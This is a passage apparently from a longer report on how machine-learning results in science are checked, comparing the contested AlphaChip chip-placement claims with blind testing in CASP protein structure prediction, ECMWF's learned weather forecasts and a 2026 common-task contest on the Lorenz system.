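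Cheng and colleagues could not reproduce Google's pre-training because they did not have the 20 TPU blocks. They trained on altered copies of public circuits instead, and the resulting networks did worse than Google's. On MemPool Group, pre-training worked with three or four altered copies but failed with five or seven. The team does not know whether more computing power would have helped.

They still used half as many GPUs and practice processes as the *Nature* paper. To justify this, they cite Google's follow-up study, which recommended a set-up with eight GPUs and described extra processes as a way to save time. Their results on Google's own version of Ariane are better evidence. Their AlphaChip runs on it reached proxy costs of 0.76 and 0.77, slightly better than Google's published 0.79. The set-up was therefore adequate for that circuit, but may not have been for larger ones.

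The results only partly answer the objection about old technologies. The 7-nanometre technology with full results is an academic model, not a factory process. Google's version of Ariane uses a commercial 7-nanometre process, but its files lack the information needed to measure timing and power. On that circuit, wires were 14 percent shorter with annealing than with AlphaChip, and 21 percent shorter with Cadence's tool.

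Cheng and colleagues also tried the 2019 version of Cadence's tool, which predates the *Nature* paper. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, its layout used 0.88 metres of wire, still less than AlphaChip's. The tool's advantage therefore probably did not come from later improvements, though this test covered only one circuit.

In the new results, AlphaChip did about as well on Ariane without the commercial tool's starting positions as with them, which supports Google on this point. The benefit that the 2023 assessment found from using those positions did not reappear with the newer code, longer training and a different technology.

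Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of Google's objections. That goes too far, because the training blocks are unavailable and there are no full results in a modern commercial process. They also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program Google now recommends for placing standard cells, because they wanted to assess the method in the original paper. Their main comparison therefore does not test AlphaChip as its developers would now run it.

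### *Nature*'s response

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* warned readers in a note that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question" and said its editors were investigating. A commentary that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author.

The investigation included a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, it ended in April 2024 in their favour, and a *Nature* editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed the note and published an addendum in which the paper's authors describe the method in more detail. Google released the pre-trained network at about the same time.

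Markov replied that the addendum resolved none of his main concerns. Its new results came from one more private TPU block, and without the training data nobody could check whether a public test circuit had been used in pre-training. *Nature*'s editors and reviewers saw no need for a correction or retraction, but their decision did not give outsiders a way to repeat the test.

Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn and favours deriving the reward from human experts' layouts rather than from a fixed formula.

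### What outsiders can check without the original circuits

Anyone with the Cadence licences can rerun most of the UCSD tests, and other researchers have reproduced the annealing results. These tests are strong evidence that the released AlphaChip is slower than annealing on public circuits and usually produces longer wires. They also show that the annealing baseline in the *Nature* paper was probably too weak.

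Tests on public processors cannot show that the *Nature* results were wrong. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks, because Google developed it for those blocks and pre-trained it on them. Outsiders also cannot judge how good the human layouts were or how closely the training blocks resembled the test blocks.

Even people with access to Google's circuits disagreed. The second Google team had 20 TPU blocks and concluded that pre-training helped little and that improved annealing usually won. Goldie and colleagues reported the opposite, and Google's committee sided with them. Outsiders can compare the two accounts but cannot run either test.

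## Protein structure and weather: results that held up when outsiders ran the test

Unlike AlphaChip's developers, researchers who predict protein structures have, since 1994, submitted their predictions to independent organizers who withhold the correct structures until the predictions are in. Weather forecasters can't see the answers in advance either, because they are predicting weather that hasn't happened yet. Machine learning has done very well on both kinds of test.

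### A contest to replace self-scoring

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence quickly, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the number of proteins with a measured shape at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

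In the early 1990s, methods for computing a protein's shape from its sequence seemed to be improving fast, but Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that they disappointed in practice. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted a structure they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore organised a blind test in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since.

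Laboratories tell the organisers of the CASP prediction contest about protein structures they have not yet published or, in some cases, finished measuring. The organisers release the proteins' sequences, and teams submit their models before the structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measurements, knowing the teams only by number. Under the rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), assessors cannot compete in the part they judge, and all predictions and scores go online. Teams therefore can't leave out their failures the way many developers of fluid solvers apparently did.

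In the first contest, predictions for proteins unlike any with a known structure were essentially random. Predictions improved somewhat in later rounds, but progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

CASP's main metric for single proteins is GDT-TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as it can, then finds the percentage of amino acids in which a particular carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position. The score is the average of these four percentages.

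A GDT-TS score around 20 is mostly chance, and around 50 the overall shape is right. Above 95, a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. One badly placed section would greatly worsen an average of squared distances, but GDT-TS still counts the sections the model got right.

In the 2020 round, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT-TS of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best model from any other group scored below 60. Jumper and colleagues, who developed AlphaFold 2, report that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

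CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an entry lies above the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0 and the next group's to 92.1. These sums show how far AlphaFold 2 led its rivals, but an entry can earn a high z-score just because the field is weak, so the small error in ångströms is better evidence that the predictions were good.

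The assessors were suspicious at first. One, Nick Grishin, said the unknown group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, suggested a test on which nobody could cheat. For almost a decade they had been trying to work out the structure of a microbe's membrane protein. They had measured how its crystals scattered X-rays, but such measurements lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape. Generally, only a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing information.

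Researchers readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model, which scored around 80. The next best models scored around 55 and were poor starting points for solving it. This was stronger evidence than an ordinary hidden test provides, because nobody had solved the structure when AlphaFold 2 made its prediction.

The number of entrants can be much larger than the number of independent methods. Of the 20 highest-ranking groups on the same protein, 12 submitted the output of one public program run by the Chinese company Tencent, in some cases with small changes.

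Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 themselves on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after they had collected their training data. They left out chains that closely resembled a training structure. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than in the contest. Part of the difference is probably because they scored whole chains, whereas the contest figure is for domains, the compact units within a chain. Whole-chain scores also include small mistakes in how the domains fit together, which add up.

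Many scientists concluded that the problem of predicting the structure of single protein chains was solved. Lupas and colleagues agreed for most proteins, provided the protein folds into a stable shape and AlphaFold 2 can use the databases of known sequences and structures. They added that the program did not predict how a protein reaches its shape, how the shape changes, or which other molecules the protein binds.

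### What CASP has found since

Later rounds have tested some of these harder tasks. In 2022, methods built on AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 round, the latest with a full published assessment, in which 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 models for 101 targets.

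| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as close to the measurements as experimental error allows |
| Protein complexes | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting where the chains touch |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | The most successful group still did poorly on three of eight |
| RNA with no known related structure | Almost all predictions poor |
| Position of a drug-like molecule in a protein | AlphaFold 3, a later version, was accurate enough for chemists about half the time |
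| How strongly such molecules bind | Rank correlation of 0.42 with the measured strengths |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Partial success on five of ten |

Even for single proteins, some errors remain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that the teams missed no overall fold but had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular sections and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. Most of the lower scores were for proteins with more than 500 amino acids.

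Kryshtafovych and colleagues report the best model for each target separately from the best single group's results. This matters because a scientist with a new protein cannot know in advance which of 110 groups will do best on it. For nearly all the drug-like molecules, at least one group submitted an accurate position, but most individual methods failed on many of them.

CASP also includes baselines. For the drug-like molecules, these were AlphaFold 3 and AutoDock Vina, a popular older program. AlphaFold 3 did better than every participating group. But most of these targets came from drug companies' projects on well-known proteins, and similar structures were already public. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another benchmark in which such methods did much worse on unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule. CASP's targets were too familiar to reveal this weakness, even though the answers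 were hidden.

On the 2024 RNA targets, deep learning did no better than traditional methods, contradicting claims that it had solved RNA structure prediction. Both approaches failed badly without a related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data. The public archive released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

Because progress seemed to have stalled, the organisers built the 2026 round around tasks on which deep learning does badly, such as antibodies, RNA and molecules with several shapes. The teams finished predicting in September, and the results came out around the start of the conference in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) list several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including those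 for single proteins, protein complexes overall and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising model. The report relies on the winners' own account and gives only ranks, so it does not show whether predictions for antibodies have become accurate enough to use.

### A weather baseline that newcomers do not choose

National weather services run physics-based models every day. These models simulate the movement of the air, and meteorologists have improved them for decades. The services archive their forecasts and score them against the weather that followed. A developer of a learned model can therefore compare it with the best existing forecasts for the same days, and would find it hard to justify a weaker baseline.

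The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation supported by 35 countries, runs one of the leading physics-based models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining an earlier short-range forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and other sources.

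A reanalysis is a similar reconstruction of past weather, made with one fixed version of the procedure. Most learned weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one before. They forecast further ahead by using their own predictions as input.

Several early models of this kind came from technology companies, including NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Two ECMWF scientists, Lang and Magnusson (2025), write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such models matched or exceeded physics-based ones. They also write that the early models' forecasts were too smooth. Developers had trained the models to minimise squared error, which rewards blurring when the outcome is uncertain.

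Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two neighbouring valleys and none on the other, and each valley is equally likely to be hit. A blurred forecast of 20 millimetres for both is off by 20 in each valley, so its squared errors always add up to 800. A forecast that picks one valley has a total squared error of zero half the time and 3,200 the other half, which averages 1,600. The blurred forecast gets the better score, although it describes weather that will not happen.

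Weather services deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts with small differences. One metric for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = average distance of the forecasts from the outcome − half the average distance between forecasts

If an ensemble's two forecasts for the first valley are 0 and 40 millimetres, its average error is 20 whichever outcome occurs. The average distance between forecasts is also 20, counting each forecast's distance of zero from itself. The metric subtracts half that distance from the error, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10. If both forecasts are 20 millimetres, the score is 20 − 0 = 20, which is worse. Training on this metric therefore favours predictions of distinct, realistic storms. ECMWF used it to train its own ensemble model.

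### Into daily use at ECMWF

ECMWF put its first learned model, AIFS Single, into daily operation on 25 February 2025, alongside the IFS. It was the first global learned model in the regular service of an international forecasting centre. ECMWF (2025) reported improvements of up to 20 percent over physics-based models, including for tropical cyclone tracks, and that making a forecast took about a thousandth of the energy. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July with 51 forecasts per run.

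Lang and Magnusson compared AIFS ENS with the physics-based ensemble on forecasts from more than 700 start times, two a day from March 2024 to the beginning of March 2025. They scored each forecast at 15 lead times, from one to 15 days ahead. The training data ended in 2023, so they could not include the test period.

The learned ensemble was better for most quantities in the upper air, by up to 25 percent, though that was the largest of many improvements and the typical gain was smaller. Compared with readings at ground stations, it was better for temperature at all 15 points and for rain and snow in the first half of the forecast, but worse for wind speed. It was also worse for some conditions high in the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson report all the comparisons, including those where the ensemble was worse, which few of the fluid-flow papers did.

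ECMWF had built both models, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had little reason to weaken the baseline, since the IFS was its main product and remains in service. The national weather services that use ECMWF's forecasts also receive forecasts from both models and can compare them with their own observations. According to formal conclusions printed in ECMWF's newsletter, learned forecasts were more skilful for many quantities and "less jumpy", changing less from one run to the next.

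### Scoring against an estimate of the weather

Observations are sparse over oceans and in much of the upper air, so meteorologists often score forecasts against an analysis or reanalysis instead. These are estimates, and a model trained on them can learn their errors.

In a hypothetical mountain valley, the reanalysis is always 2 degrees too warm, so it gives 12 degrees when a thermometer reads 10. A learned model that has picked up this error forecasts 12, and a physics-based model forecasts 10.5. Scored against the reanalysis, the learned model has no error and the physics-based model is off by 1.5 degrees, but against the thermometer, the learned model is off by 2 degrees and the physics-based model by only 0.5.

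The bias can also work against the machine-learning model. When Lang and Magnusson scored AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's analyses, AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse in the first days of the forecast. The disadvantage disappeared when they used weather balloons and ground stations, probably because each analysis contains a short forecast by the IFS, the physics-based model, and so shares some of its errors. The gains at ground stations are therefore more convincing, because the readings do not depend on either model.

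The learned models also still rely on physics for their starting point, since AIFS uses the same analyses as the IFS. The success of AIFS shows that a network can replace the step from today's weather to next week's, not that it can replace the whole forecasting system. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial of a model that makes forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis.

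### Record-breaking weather

A model can have a good average score and still forecast rare events badly. If one day in a thousand sets a weather record and a model's error doubles on that day, its average error rises by only 0.1 percent. Yet forecasts matter most on those days. Records are a particular concern for learned models because, by definition, they lie outside the range of the training data for that place. The equations in a physics-based model still hold on such days, although meteorologists have also tuned its approximations, such as those for clouds, on past weather.

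Lang and Magnusson describe two extreme events from April 2025. Storm Hans brought as much as 446 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme but predicted too little precipitation. AIFS ENS fell further short, probably in part because its grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide, compared with 9 for the IFS. At the end of the month, France had a heatwave that the IFS underestimated even a day ahead, while AIFS ENS came closer to the measured temperatures.

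Two events are too few to show which model forecasts extremes better. A proper comparison needs many, and it must also count the days when a model forecast a record that did not occur. Scoring only the days when a record was broken would favour a model that forecasts records far too often.

### Hidden answers and future answers

CASP is a blind test only if no team learns a structure before predicting it, whether from a laboratory's early presentation or from a colleague. Weather forecasts don't depend on secrecy because the weather they predict hasn't happened yet, and anyone with a thermometer can help check them.

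But weather is guaranteed to be unseen test data only if the forecasts are issued before it happens. ECMWF compared the ensembles in June 2025, after the whole test year had passed. Its scientists could in principle have tried several versions of the model on that year and kept the best, which is the kind of selection that CASP prevents. The forecasts that AIFS ENS has issued since July 2025 don't have this problem.

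Weather also supplies far more tests. CASP had 101 targets in its 2024 round, while weather forecasts can be checked against new observations every few hours all over the world, though neighbouring days and places are too similar to count as fully independent tests. The advantage shrinks for longer forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) introduces an experimental ECMWF model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and a year contains only about nine separate six-week periods.

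In both fields, scientists already collect the data needed to check predictions. Biologists measure protein structures to understand proteins, and weather services need observations to make their forecasts. Few of the other fields have a similar supply of new test data. Civil wars begin too rarely, chip companies keep their circuits private, and hospitals make new scans every day but seldom give them to independent evaluators.

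Researchers in the two fields also mostly agree on what a correct answer is. Temperatures and stable protein structures can be measured, and a prediction is either close to the measurement or not. The Virtual Cell Challenge had hidden answers too, but entrants could raise their scores by exaggerating their predictions. CASP has a similar problem with flexible molecules. In 2024, entrants had to predict the range of shapes taken by a short, flexible link between two parts of a protein, and CASP compared their predictions with two kinds of measurement. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other.

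For fluid flow, the target is clear and anyone can generate new cases. The field has lacked a referee to choose the cases, the required accuracy and the baseline. A common task framework can provide one, but it needs funding. Governments fund ECMWF, and the US National Institutes of Health has supported CASP.

Public funding is not always enough to keep an independent test running. A forum post by [VENETO] boboviz (2025), relaying a report by the news site STAT, describes a one-time gift from Google DeepMind to keep CASP running for about 12 months. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. Blind scoring makes it hard for a donor to influence the results, but it does not prevent a donor from influencing which problems the organisers include. Even when it depends on money from its most successful entrant, CASP is better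 placed than most of the other fields, where outside testing has depended on a few researchers choosing to do it themselves.

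## A shared hidden test for models of physical systems

CASP has tested predictions of protein structure for three decades, but researchers who model fluids, earthquakes or nuclear reactors mostly still score their own work. In 2025 Kutz and colleagues proposed a standing hidden test for these fields, called a common task framework for science and engineering. A first version, released the same year, covered two textbook systems, and outsiders competed on one of them in spring 2026. Their entries are early evidence of how well the format works for models of physical systems.

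### A format from speech and language research

The common task framework developed in speech recognition and language processing. The computational linguist Mark Liberman, who introduced the idea, described it as public data, an agreed scoring rule and competing methods. In Donoho's account, as retold by Kutz and colleagues, the framework consists of a public training dataset, enrolled competitors who all try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each competitor's rule on test data that nobody else can see.

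Liberman also observed that scores tend to improve at a steady percentage rate until they reach a limit set by the quality of the data. The organisers then need a harder test. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was once a standard test for image recognition. Even fairly simple programs now read its digits better than people do, so researchers have moved on to harder collections such as ImageNet.

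Kutz and colleagues suggest that the natural sciences were slow to adopt the format because physicists usually start from equations derived from general principles. A contest measures only how well the predictions fit. Kutz and colleagues accept that it cannot show whether a method is mathematically sound and gives an incomplete picture of its merit.

### Why public benchmarks were not enough

Researchers in these fields could already compare methods on shared test problems from PDEBench and The Well, a large collection of physics simulations. Kutz and colleagues object that in all existing benchmarks for dynamic systems, developers test their own methods on data they can see. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to PDEBench and The Well by name.

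A developer who has the test answers can pick the best of many training runs, as in Kutz and colleagues' example of 1,000 restarts. The developer can also keep adjusting a method to those answers without meaning to cheat. Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this "implicit optimization on the test set" in *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*. Shared data and an agreed metric prevent neither practice. The argument explains how self-reported scores can mislead, but not how often they do.

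### Twelve scores for two chaotic systems

Wyder and colleagues turned the proposal into software and data. Their first system is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, as a drastically simplified model of air that rises when heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

The numbers x, y and z describe the state of the system, and σ, r and b are constants. With the constants that Wyder and colleagues chose, the system is chaotic, so two almost identical states soon diverge. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, which is roughly 22 time steps in these data.

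The other system, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, describes irregular waves along a line, such as the wrinkles in a flame front. Its state is 1,024 numbers, one for each point on the line.

After about three Lyapunov times, even a solver with the correct equations drifts from the true path. Wyder and colleagues therefore score the beginning of a forecast on accuracy and the end on statistics, much as meteorologists expect a weather forecast to predict tomorrow's conditions but a climate forecast to predict only typical conditions.

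| Test | Training data | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 10,000 clean steps | Short-time and long-time forecast |
| Noise | 10,000 steps with medium noise, and 10,000 with high noise | Reconstruction of the clean data and long-time forecast, at each noise level |
| Scarce data | 100 clean steps, and 100 noisy ones | Short-time and long-time forecast from each |
| New parameters | Three runs of 10,000 steps, each with a different constant, plus 100 steps from the new case | Short-time forecast for a constant inside the range of the three, and for one outside it |

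That makes twelve scores for each system, and the overall score is their average. Entrants may train a separate model for every task.

### Scoring a forecast by hand

The formula for the short-time and reconstruction scores is

score = 100 × (1 − size of the error / size of the true values)

where "size" means the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose the true values of one variable over two steps are 3 and 4. Their size is √(9 + 16) = 5. A method predicts 3 and 3, so its errors are 0 and 1, with a size of 1. Its score is 100 × (1 − 1/5) = 80.

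If the true values are 3 and 4, a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of zeros has errors of 3 and 4, the same size as the true values, and scores 0. A forecast of −3 and −4 has errors of 6 and 8, a size of 10, and scores −100. This is the lowest possible score, and a method that produces no forecast also gets it.

For the long-time score on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, Wyder and colleagues apply the same formula to the strength of the waves at each wavelength, and a prediction of all zeros again scores 0. The Lorenz system has no waves to compare, so they sort the last 500 values of each variable into 41 bins and compare the counts with those from the true data.

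With only four bins, the true counts might be 100, 150, 150 and 100, and a method's counts 50, 200, 200 and 50. The differences add up to 200, or 0.4 of the 500 values, so the score is 60. A forecast of zeros puts all 500 values into one bin. If that bin should hold 150, the differences add up to 700 and the score is −40. With 41 bins, a forecast of zeros scores about −93. The rule that such a forecast scores 0 therefore fails for five of the twelve Lorenz scores, and its overall Lorenz score is −39.

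On the short-time Lorenz forecast from 100 clean steps, one of the best networks scored 66.6, barely more than the 66.0 scored by always predicting the average of the training data.

### What the organisers found

Wyder and colleagues ran all the methods in their results table themselves. They tuned each method for up to eight hours on a GPU for each prediction task, using only training data. They then trained each method five times with different random seeds where possible, and reported the average score and the spread instead of the best run.

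The table below lists overall scores for some of the 13 methods. An LSTM is a network with an internal memory, designed for sequences. A reservoir computer feeds the data into a large network with fixed random connections and trains only the final step. PyKoopman is a software package that looks for quantities that change in a simple, linear way.

| Method | Lorenz | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
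| LSTM | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| DeepONet | 57.8 | 7.0 |
| Reservoir computer | 54.9 | 18.9 |
| Fourier neural operator | 20.5 | −18.5 |
| PyKoopman | 8.3 | −20.1 |
| Physics-informed neural network | −8.5 | Not reported |
| Baseline: average of the training data | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Baseline: zeros | −39.0 | 0.0 |

On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, only five of twelve methods beat a forecast of zeros. The reservoir computer, which ranked first, scored 99.97 on the short-time forecast from clean data but −100 on both forecasts from 100 noisy steps. Wyder and colleagues point out that the small datasets put large models at a disadvantage and that some methods were designed for other uses. The Fourier neural operator, for example, was not designed to forecast one step after another.

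Many scores varied greatly between runs. On the Lorenz system, the reservoir computer's long-time score with medium noise averaged −33, with a standard deviation of 70. The Fourier neural operator's long-time score on clean data averaged −34, with a standard deviation of 75.

Wyder and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 for every overall score, which cannot reflect the variation between runs. If task scores vary independently, the paper's figures imply that the reservoir computer's overall Lorenz score varies by about 7 points between runs and the LSTM's by about 3. Averaging five runs reduces the reservoir computer's variation to about 3 points, which is as large as the gap between its score and DeepONet's, so the order of those two models is uncertain.

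The table also seems to contain a copying error, and hiding the test answers does not protect against such mistakes by the referee. SINDy, a method that searches for a short equation to fit the data, has exactly the same averages and spreads on the scarce-data tasks as a variant of the LSTM, although SINDy's other Lorenz scores do not vary at all.

The organisers were not neutral either, because Kutz, who leads the project, helped develop three of the methods compared, including SINDy and PyKoopman. But none of the three finished in the top six on the Lorenz system or did better than predicting all zeros on the other, so there is no sign that the organisers favoured them.

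Wyder and colleagues cite McGreivy and Hakim's audit as a reason for their project, but they do not compare the learned methods with classical solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time, as critics of learned fluid solvers had asked. They first wanted to know whether the methods were reasonably accurate at all. A high score in this framework is therefore not evidence of a speed-up over classical solvers.

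### Versions for reactors and earthquakes

The nuclear version, by Price and colleagues, has datasets from five systems, but the first results cover only one, a simulated molten salt reactor whose pumps and cooling fluctuate. Price and colleagues added a baseline that repeats the last observed state at every later step. It scored 62.7, and only PyKoopman, with 71.0, did better. The baseline is strong because the reactor's state changes slowly. Researchers who compared their network only with other networks could easily have missed how well it does.

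PyKoopman's first place depends on how the organisers score failure. The reservoir computer scored at least 66 on ten of the twelve tasks and −100 on the other two, for an average of 57.2. If the lowest possible score had been 0 instead of −100, its average would have been 73.9 and it would have come first. An engineer with plenty of data would probably prefer the reservoir computer, since both failures were on scarce, noisy data. This supports the organisers' advice to look at all twelve scores and makes the overall ranking less useful.

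Price and colleagues also introduce a task specific to reactors. In some reactor designs, instruments can't survive in the core, so a method has to work out the state of the whole core from a few sensors elsewhere. They have not yet scored any methods on this task.

The seismic version has two simulated datasets and one real one, recorded using an undersea telecommunications cable as a line of sensors. Yermakov and colleagues proposed opening it on 1 September 2026 as a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Until a contest opens, researchers can use the project's software to test their own methods on public datasets, so the results are again self-reported.

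### The Lorenz contest of 2026

AI-DEEDS, a workshop at a computing conference on energy, ran the first Lorenz contest on Kaggle from March to May 2026, with $1,000 in prizes. Unlike the scores in the earlier tables, the contest's scores come from outside entrants, four of whom described their entries in papers.

In *LSTM Variants for Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Gokhman (2026) used the same procedure for every task and changed only the type of network and its training rule. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *Adaptive Reservoir Computing for Multi-Scenario Chaotic System Forecasting*, used reservoir computers throughout but trained and ran them differently for each kind of task. The other two entrants combined several methods: Li (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark*, and Lu (2026), in *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge*.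 (They are not the Li and Lu who led the work on the Fourier neural operator and DeepONet.)

| Entry | Approach | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gokhman | Seven networks, one procedure for all tasks | 45.72 to 58.81 |
| Zaregarizi and Yavari | Reservoir computers, with a strategy for each kind of task | 74.91 |
| Li | A different method for each group of tasks | 79.63 |
| Lu | A different method for each kind of score | 83.86 |

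Entrants who fitted their methods more closely to the scoring scored higher. Four entries are too few to establish a rule, but Lu and Li both recorded their progress step by step and reached the same conclusion about their own work.

The contest also exposed some weak methods. Lu had trained a transformer, a modern type of neural network, to remove noise from the data, but replacing it with a smoothing filter from 1964 raised the overall score from 78.83 to 80.99. Lu then stopped assuming that more complex models would do better and also tested every change against simple methods.

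### Forecasts made for the metric

The long-time score is based on how often each value occurs in the last 500 steps, not on the order of the values. Lu took advantage of this on several tasks. Lu ran a long simulation of the Lorenz equations, then, for each of the three variables, picked 500 values that matched the overall distribution and put them in random order.

The result has about the right number of high and low values, but it jumps from one step to the next and combines values of x, y and z that never occur together. It is like a climate forecast that has the right number of hot, cold and snowy days but may put snow on the hottest day of the year. The first entry with these shuffled endings scored 83.62, up from 82.81 at the previous milestone. Lu describes the method openly and considers it an appropriate response to the metric.

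Entrants in the Virtual Cell Challenge exploited their metrics too, by exaggerating their predictions. Wyder and colleagues use twelve scores because they expected a single number to be too crude. They acknowledge that more subtle metrics exist and say they chose simple, transparent ones. But having many scores does not prevent this kind of optimisation if entrants can submit a different forecast for each score. Lu used the fitted Lorenz equations for the first 20 steps of some forecasts and shuffled values for the last 500. The 480 steps in between did not count, so Lu filled them with an earlier model's predictions.

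An entry like this also defeats the purpose of the twelve scores, which were meant to help scientists choose a method by its strengths and weaknesses, because Lu's scores do not describe any single method that a scientist could apply to new data. Kutz and colleagues respond to worries about score-chasing by saying that the goal is new methods, not higher scores, but a leaderboard with prizes rewards higher scores. A better remedy would be a long-time metric that also compared successive steps, or all three variables together, since either would penalise shuffled values.

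Some tuning is harmless. Zaregarizi and Yavari tried 30 random reservoirs on the scarce-data tasks and kept the one whose forecast had the best distribution of values. They chose it without using the hidden answers, so anyone with a real forecasting problem could do the same.

### What a leaderboard gives away

Entrants never see the test answers, but they can learn something about them from every score. The overall score is the average of twelve scores, so an entrant who changes only one scored part of the submission can multiply the change in the overall score by 12 to find the change in that part's score. By repeating this many times, an entrant can adjust a forecast to fit the hidden data.

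Li's entry shows the process. Li fitted the Lorenz equations to the training data and used them to correct the first 20 steps of one forecast. A weight set the size of the correction, and a weight of 1 replaced the old forecast with the one from the fitted equations. Li then tried eight larger weights, from 1.15 to 1.95, and the score rose each time. The final entry moves the forecast almost twice as far as the fitted equations indicate. This has no physical justification, and the best weight would probably differ for another starting state.

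However, the larger weights raised the total only from 79.58 to 79.62, equivalent to about half a point on one of the twelve scores. Li's change of method for the noisy long-time forecasts had added 1.01. Leaderboard tuning can determine the order of close competitors, but it does not explain the large differences among the four entries.

Lu also came to treat changes on the leaderboard as a training signal after tests on the public data proved misleading. In one case, those tests indicated a gain of about 8 points on a single score, but the total rose by only 0.08, equivalent to about 1 point on that score. Here the hidden data corrected an over-optimistic estimate, but the same feedback becomes a problem when entrants use it to choose among dozens of minor variants.

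Organisers can limit the leak by allowing fewer submissions. DrivenData, which runs data-science contests, allowed three a week in a competition to forecast disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. Ohio State University's *NSF HDR launches year two ML challenge to build AI that works* announces a limit of ten a day, up from the year before. Kaggle contests often also withhold part of the test data for the final ranking, but all four Lorenz papers report scores from the public leaderboard.

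Donoho's definition already includes a stronger safeguard, in which competitors submit their prediction rule and the referee runs it. DrivenData's contest worked this way. In the Lorenz contest, entrants uploaded only a table with 27,000 rows of predictions. If they had submitted programs, the referee could have run them on fresh Lorenz data, where a weight of 1.95 chosen for one hidden trajectory would have had no special advantage.

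A hidden test also doesn't remove chance differences between runs. Gokhman found that a different training rule raised one network's score from 58.16 to 58.81 and concluded that the rule helped. But judging by the organisers' figures, an LSTM's overall score can vary by about 3 points between runs. Gokhman reports only one leaderboard score for each network, so the 0.65-point gain may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 11 points that another network lost when Gokhman added attention, a mechanism for weighting past steps.

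### Whether toy systems represent real ones

Everyone in the contest knew the equations that had produced the data. Lu and Li could therefore fit three constants and compute a forecast, which is impossible when the equations are unknown. Lu also simulated as much extra data as needed, even for a task that supplied only 100 steps. Wyder and colleagues had included that task to represent expensive measurements, but Lu's score on it is weak evidence of how well a method works when measurements are scarce.

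Entrants can also draw broad conclusions from contest results on such a system. Zaregarizi and Yavari found that their reservoir computers forecast better than fitted Lorenz equations, and suggested that the approach may outperform explicit simulation for wind power or the heating of buildings. Lu's entry, which relied heavily on simulations of those same equations, scored nine points higher than theirs. The contest therefore does not support a general preference for either approach.

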